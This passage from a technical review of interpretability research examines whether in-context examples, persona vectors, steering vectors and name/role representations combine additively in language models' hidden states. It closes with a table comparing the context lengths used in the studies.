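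A second format makes topic alone a less likely explanation. Its context consists of questions about whether the model would make a given statement, with answers that fit one of five personas, including the fairly similar psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. In the last layer of Llama, the weight on the right persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.70 over 128 exchanges, and its correlation with the log odds of the model's persona-consistent answer was 0.92. But the weight and the log odds both rise with context length, so we would expect a high correlation even if the model's answers didn't depend on the weight.

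The last layer also shows a possible interaction between persona and question. In layer 12, the hidden states for different final questions all move toward the psychopathy vector. In layer 32, the states for questions this persona would answer with "no" separate from the states for those it would answer with "yes". The right answer depends on the persona and the question together, much as the next symbol in a Markov chain depends on both the chain and the current symbol.

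### Adding context and steering

Bigelow and colleagues measured a different kind of additivity, in the model's answers. They changed the answers both by putting up to 128 example exchanges in the context and by adding a steering vector to the hidden states. The steering vector is the difference between the average hidden states for two contrasting sets of texts, such as answers that do and don't fit a persona.

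They propose that the two influences add in the log odds of the persona-consistent answer:

log odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b reflects how likely the model is to give this answer with no examples and no steering, and a and γ set the size of the two effects. The exponent 1 − α is below 1, so each new example has less effect than the one before.

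Take b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = ½ (invented values). The formula then gives these probabilities for the persona-consistent answer:

| Steering strength | 4 examples | 16 examples | 36 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| +1 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Steering with a strength of 1 always adds 2 to the log odds, but it raises the probability by 38 percentage points with 4 examples and by only 10 with 36. It also reduces the number of examples needed to reach a probability of 50% from 16 to 4. Two influences that add in log odds can therefore appear to interact when measured as probabilities.

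The formula describes the measured answers well. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers fitted the four constants to average probabilities, then predicted the probabilities at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. Across five personas, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.97 to 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.98 in Llama 3.1 70B. It was 0.96 when the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news, a task closer to the earlier ones.

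These correlations are strong, but they don't test additivity very strictly. Many of the steering strengths are only 0.1 apart, so the omitted values usually have close neighbors in the fitted data. With many examples, the model also gives the expected answer almost every time, whatever the steering. Log odds of 5 and 7 correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 99.9%, so even a large interaction would barely change the probabilities in that range. A better test is whether the formula predicts how far steering shifts the number of examples at which the two answers become equally likely. It predicted this well too, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in the three smaller models.

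Additivity also holds only for steering strengths between about −3 and 3 for some personas, and −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Beyond those ranges, the probability approaches 50% as the strength grows, even with very long contexts. If the effects still added, enough examples in the context would offset the steering. In one other model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

### Log odds or probabilities in the hidden state

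Even within the range where it holds, this result doesn't show that examples and steering move the hidden state in the same direction. If later layers read the log odds from a hidden state by a linear map w, then

w · (context part + steering part) = w · context part + w · steering part

The two effects add up even if the parts are perpendicular to each other. Bigelow and colleagues found some evidence that the direction depends on the context. Steering vectors computed after one or more examples were much less similar to the vector computed with none, and they had a weaker effect when scaled to the same length. A fixed vector can therefore have a consistent effect across contexts even though the contrast it was meant to capture changes direction.

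The derivation by Bigelow and colleagues is also in tension with the weighted-average account. It makes the strength of a persona's direction in the hidden state proportional to the persona's log odds, up to a constant, while Yan and colleagues make it proportional to the persona's probability. In the earlier example with two coins, the log odds rise in equal steps while the probability levels off, so the direction's strength can't follow both.

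The correlation of 0.92 between the weights and the log odds is consistent with both accounts, because log odds are close to a linear function of probability between 0.2 and 0.7, which is about the range of the weights in that experiment. The accounts differ much more when the model is nearly certain. Another example would then still move the hidden state noticeably if the state encoded log odds, but hardly at all if it encoded probabilities. Different layers could also encode different quantities, since a nonlinear layer can convert one into the other.

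### Separating names from roles

Researchers have also looked for other ways to write hidden states as sums. Song and Zhong (2023) split them into position and context, which left the task mixed with everything else in the text. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, make a split closer to one between task and token, separating who a name refers to from the role the prompt gives it.

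The researchers used 11 pretrained models with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and 14 kinds of relational problem, including age comparisons and biological interactions. Every context contains only two relationships among three entities. A typical prompt is "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", followed by a question about the family.

One experiment replaced the hidden states at the first "Beth" in every layer with those at "Eve" from "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". The model then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. If the states at "Eve" stored the fact that her mother is Daisy, the model should have named Daisy as Eve's mother. The swap seems to have changed the name but not the role, and this pattern held in all the models that could solve the problem.

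But name and role could be separate in this sense without adding up. Qin and colleagues therefore tested whether the hidden state for a name n in a role s has the form

a(n, s) ≈ name part(n) + role part(s)

If the additive account holds, moving a name from one role to another changes the hidden state by the same vector, whichever name it is. Researchers estimated this vector by placing one name in two roles and subtracting one hidden state from the other. In another prompt, they added the vector to the hidden states of one name and subtracted it from those of a second name. Under the additive account, the model should then answer as if the two names had swapped roles. The researchers report that names and roles combine additively across models and tasks.

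This is the same two-by-two test as for task and token, carried out by intervening in pretrained models. It is the closest existing evidence that such models can keep an abstract property separate from the word that carries it. However, it can miss interactions that don't affect the answer, which the variance test would catch. It also tests a role in a family rather than a task, and its prompts are even shorter than those with 20 demonstrations.

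### What accuracy in long prompts can show

Some studies of in-context learning use much longer prompts. Bertsch and colleagues, for example, gave models up to thousands of demonstrations. But such studies mainly measure accuracy, which can improve for reasons unrelated to task vectors.

A model's behavior can change suddenly even if its hidden state changes gradually. As the number of examples grows, accuracy may follow an S-shaped curve, barely changing at first, then rising quickly, then leveling off. This curve does not show that the task vector appears suddenly in the middle. In the invented example above, the log odds rise smoothly while the probability goes from 12% with 4 examples to 88% with 36.

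Continued improvement also doesn't show that the model is still identifying the task. In the 12 models, the right task usually had the largest weight after four demonstrations. If accuracy keeps rising after hundreds of demonstrations, something other than identifying which known task applies must be contributing. The model might be refining its representation of that task or, when the labels are swapped, learning a new mapping. It might also be copying answers from similar demonstrations through induction heads, which contribute more as the context grows.

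A more direct experiment would extract task vectors from prompts with 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations and inject each into a prompt that contains only a query. If accuracy with the injected vectors stopped improving while accuracy with the full prompt kept rising, the additional demonstrations would be helping in a way that a single vector doesn't capture. If both kept rising together, researchers could check whether the vector from 1,000 demonstrations is still a weighted sum of the vectors for individual demonstrations.

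None of the studies discussed here measures task vectors in this way in prompts longer than a few thousand tokens. The longest prompts, in the persona experiments, contain 128 exchanges, or about 4,000 tokens if each exchange takes around 30. The experiments that reconstruct function vectors from demonstrations use at most 20 demonstrations.

The table lists the longest context used in each main test of an additive claim and in the two pretrained-model experiments that come closest to testing separation. Token counts marked "about" are estimates.

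| Study | Models | Longest context | What the study tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Small transformers trained for the study | 128 to 192 tokens | Whether hidden states are a task part plus a token part |
| Yan and colleagues | 12 pretrained models, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | 20 demonstrations, about 80 tokens | Whether hidden states approach the right task vector |
| Yan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 128 exchanges, about 4,000 tokens | Whether hidden states approach the right persona vector |
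| Bigelow and colleagues | Four pretrained models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 128 exchanges, about 4,000 tokens | Whether context and steering add in log odds |
| Qin and colleagues | 11 pretrained models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Two relationships and a question | Whether names and roles add |
| Wang and colleagues | Six pretrained models, 1 to 27 billion parameters | 10 demonstrations, and 20 in a preliminary check | Whether demonstrations sum to a function vector |
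| Xiong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 60 demonstrations, about 360 tokens | Whether a weighted average of task vectors blends tasks |
| Todd and colleagues | GPT-J and Llama 2 | 10 demonstrations | Whether vectors for different tasks compose |
| Shi and colleagues | Three vision-language models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 3 demonstrations with images | Whether vectors for subtasks add |
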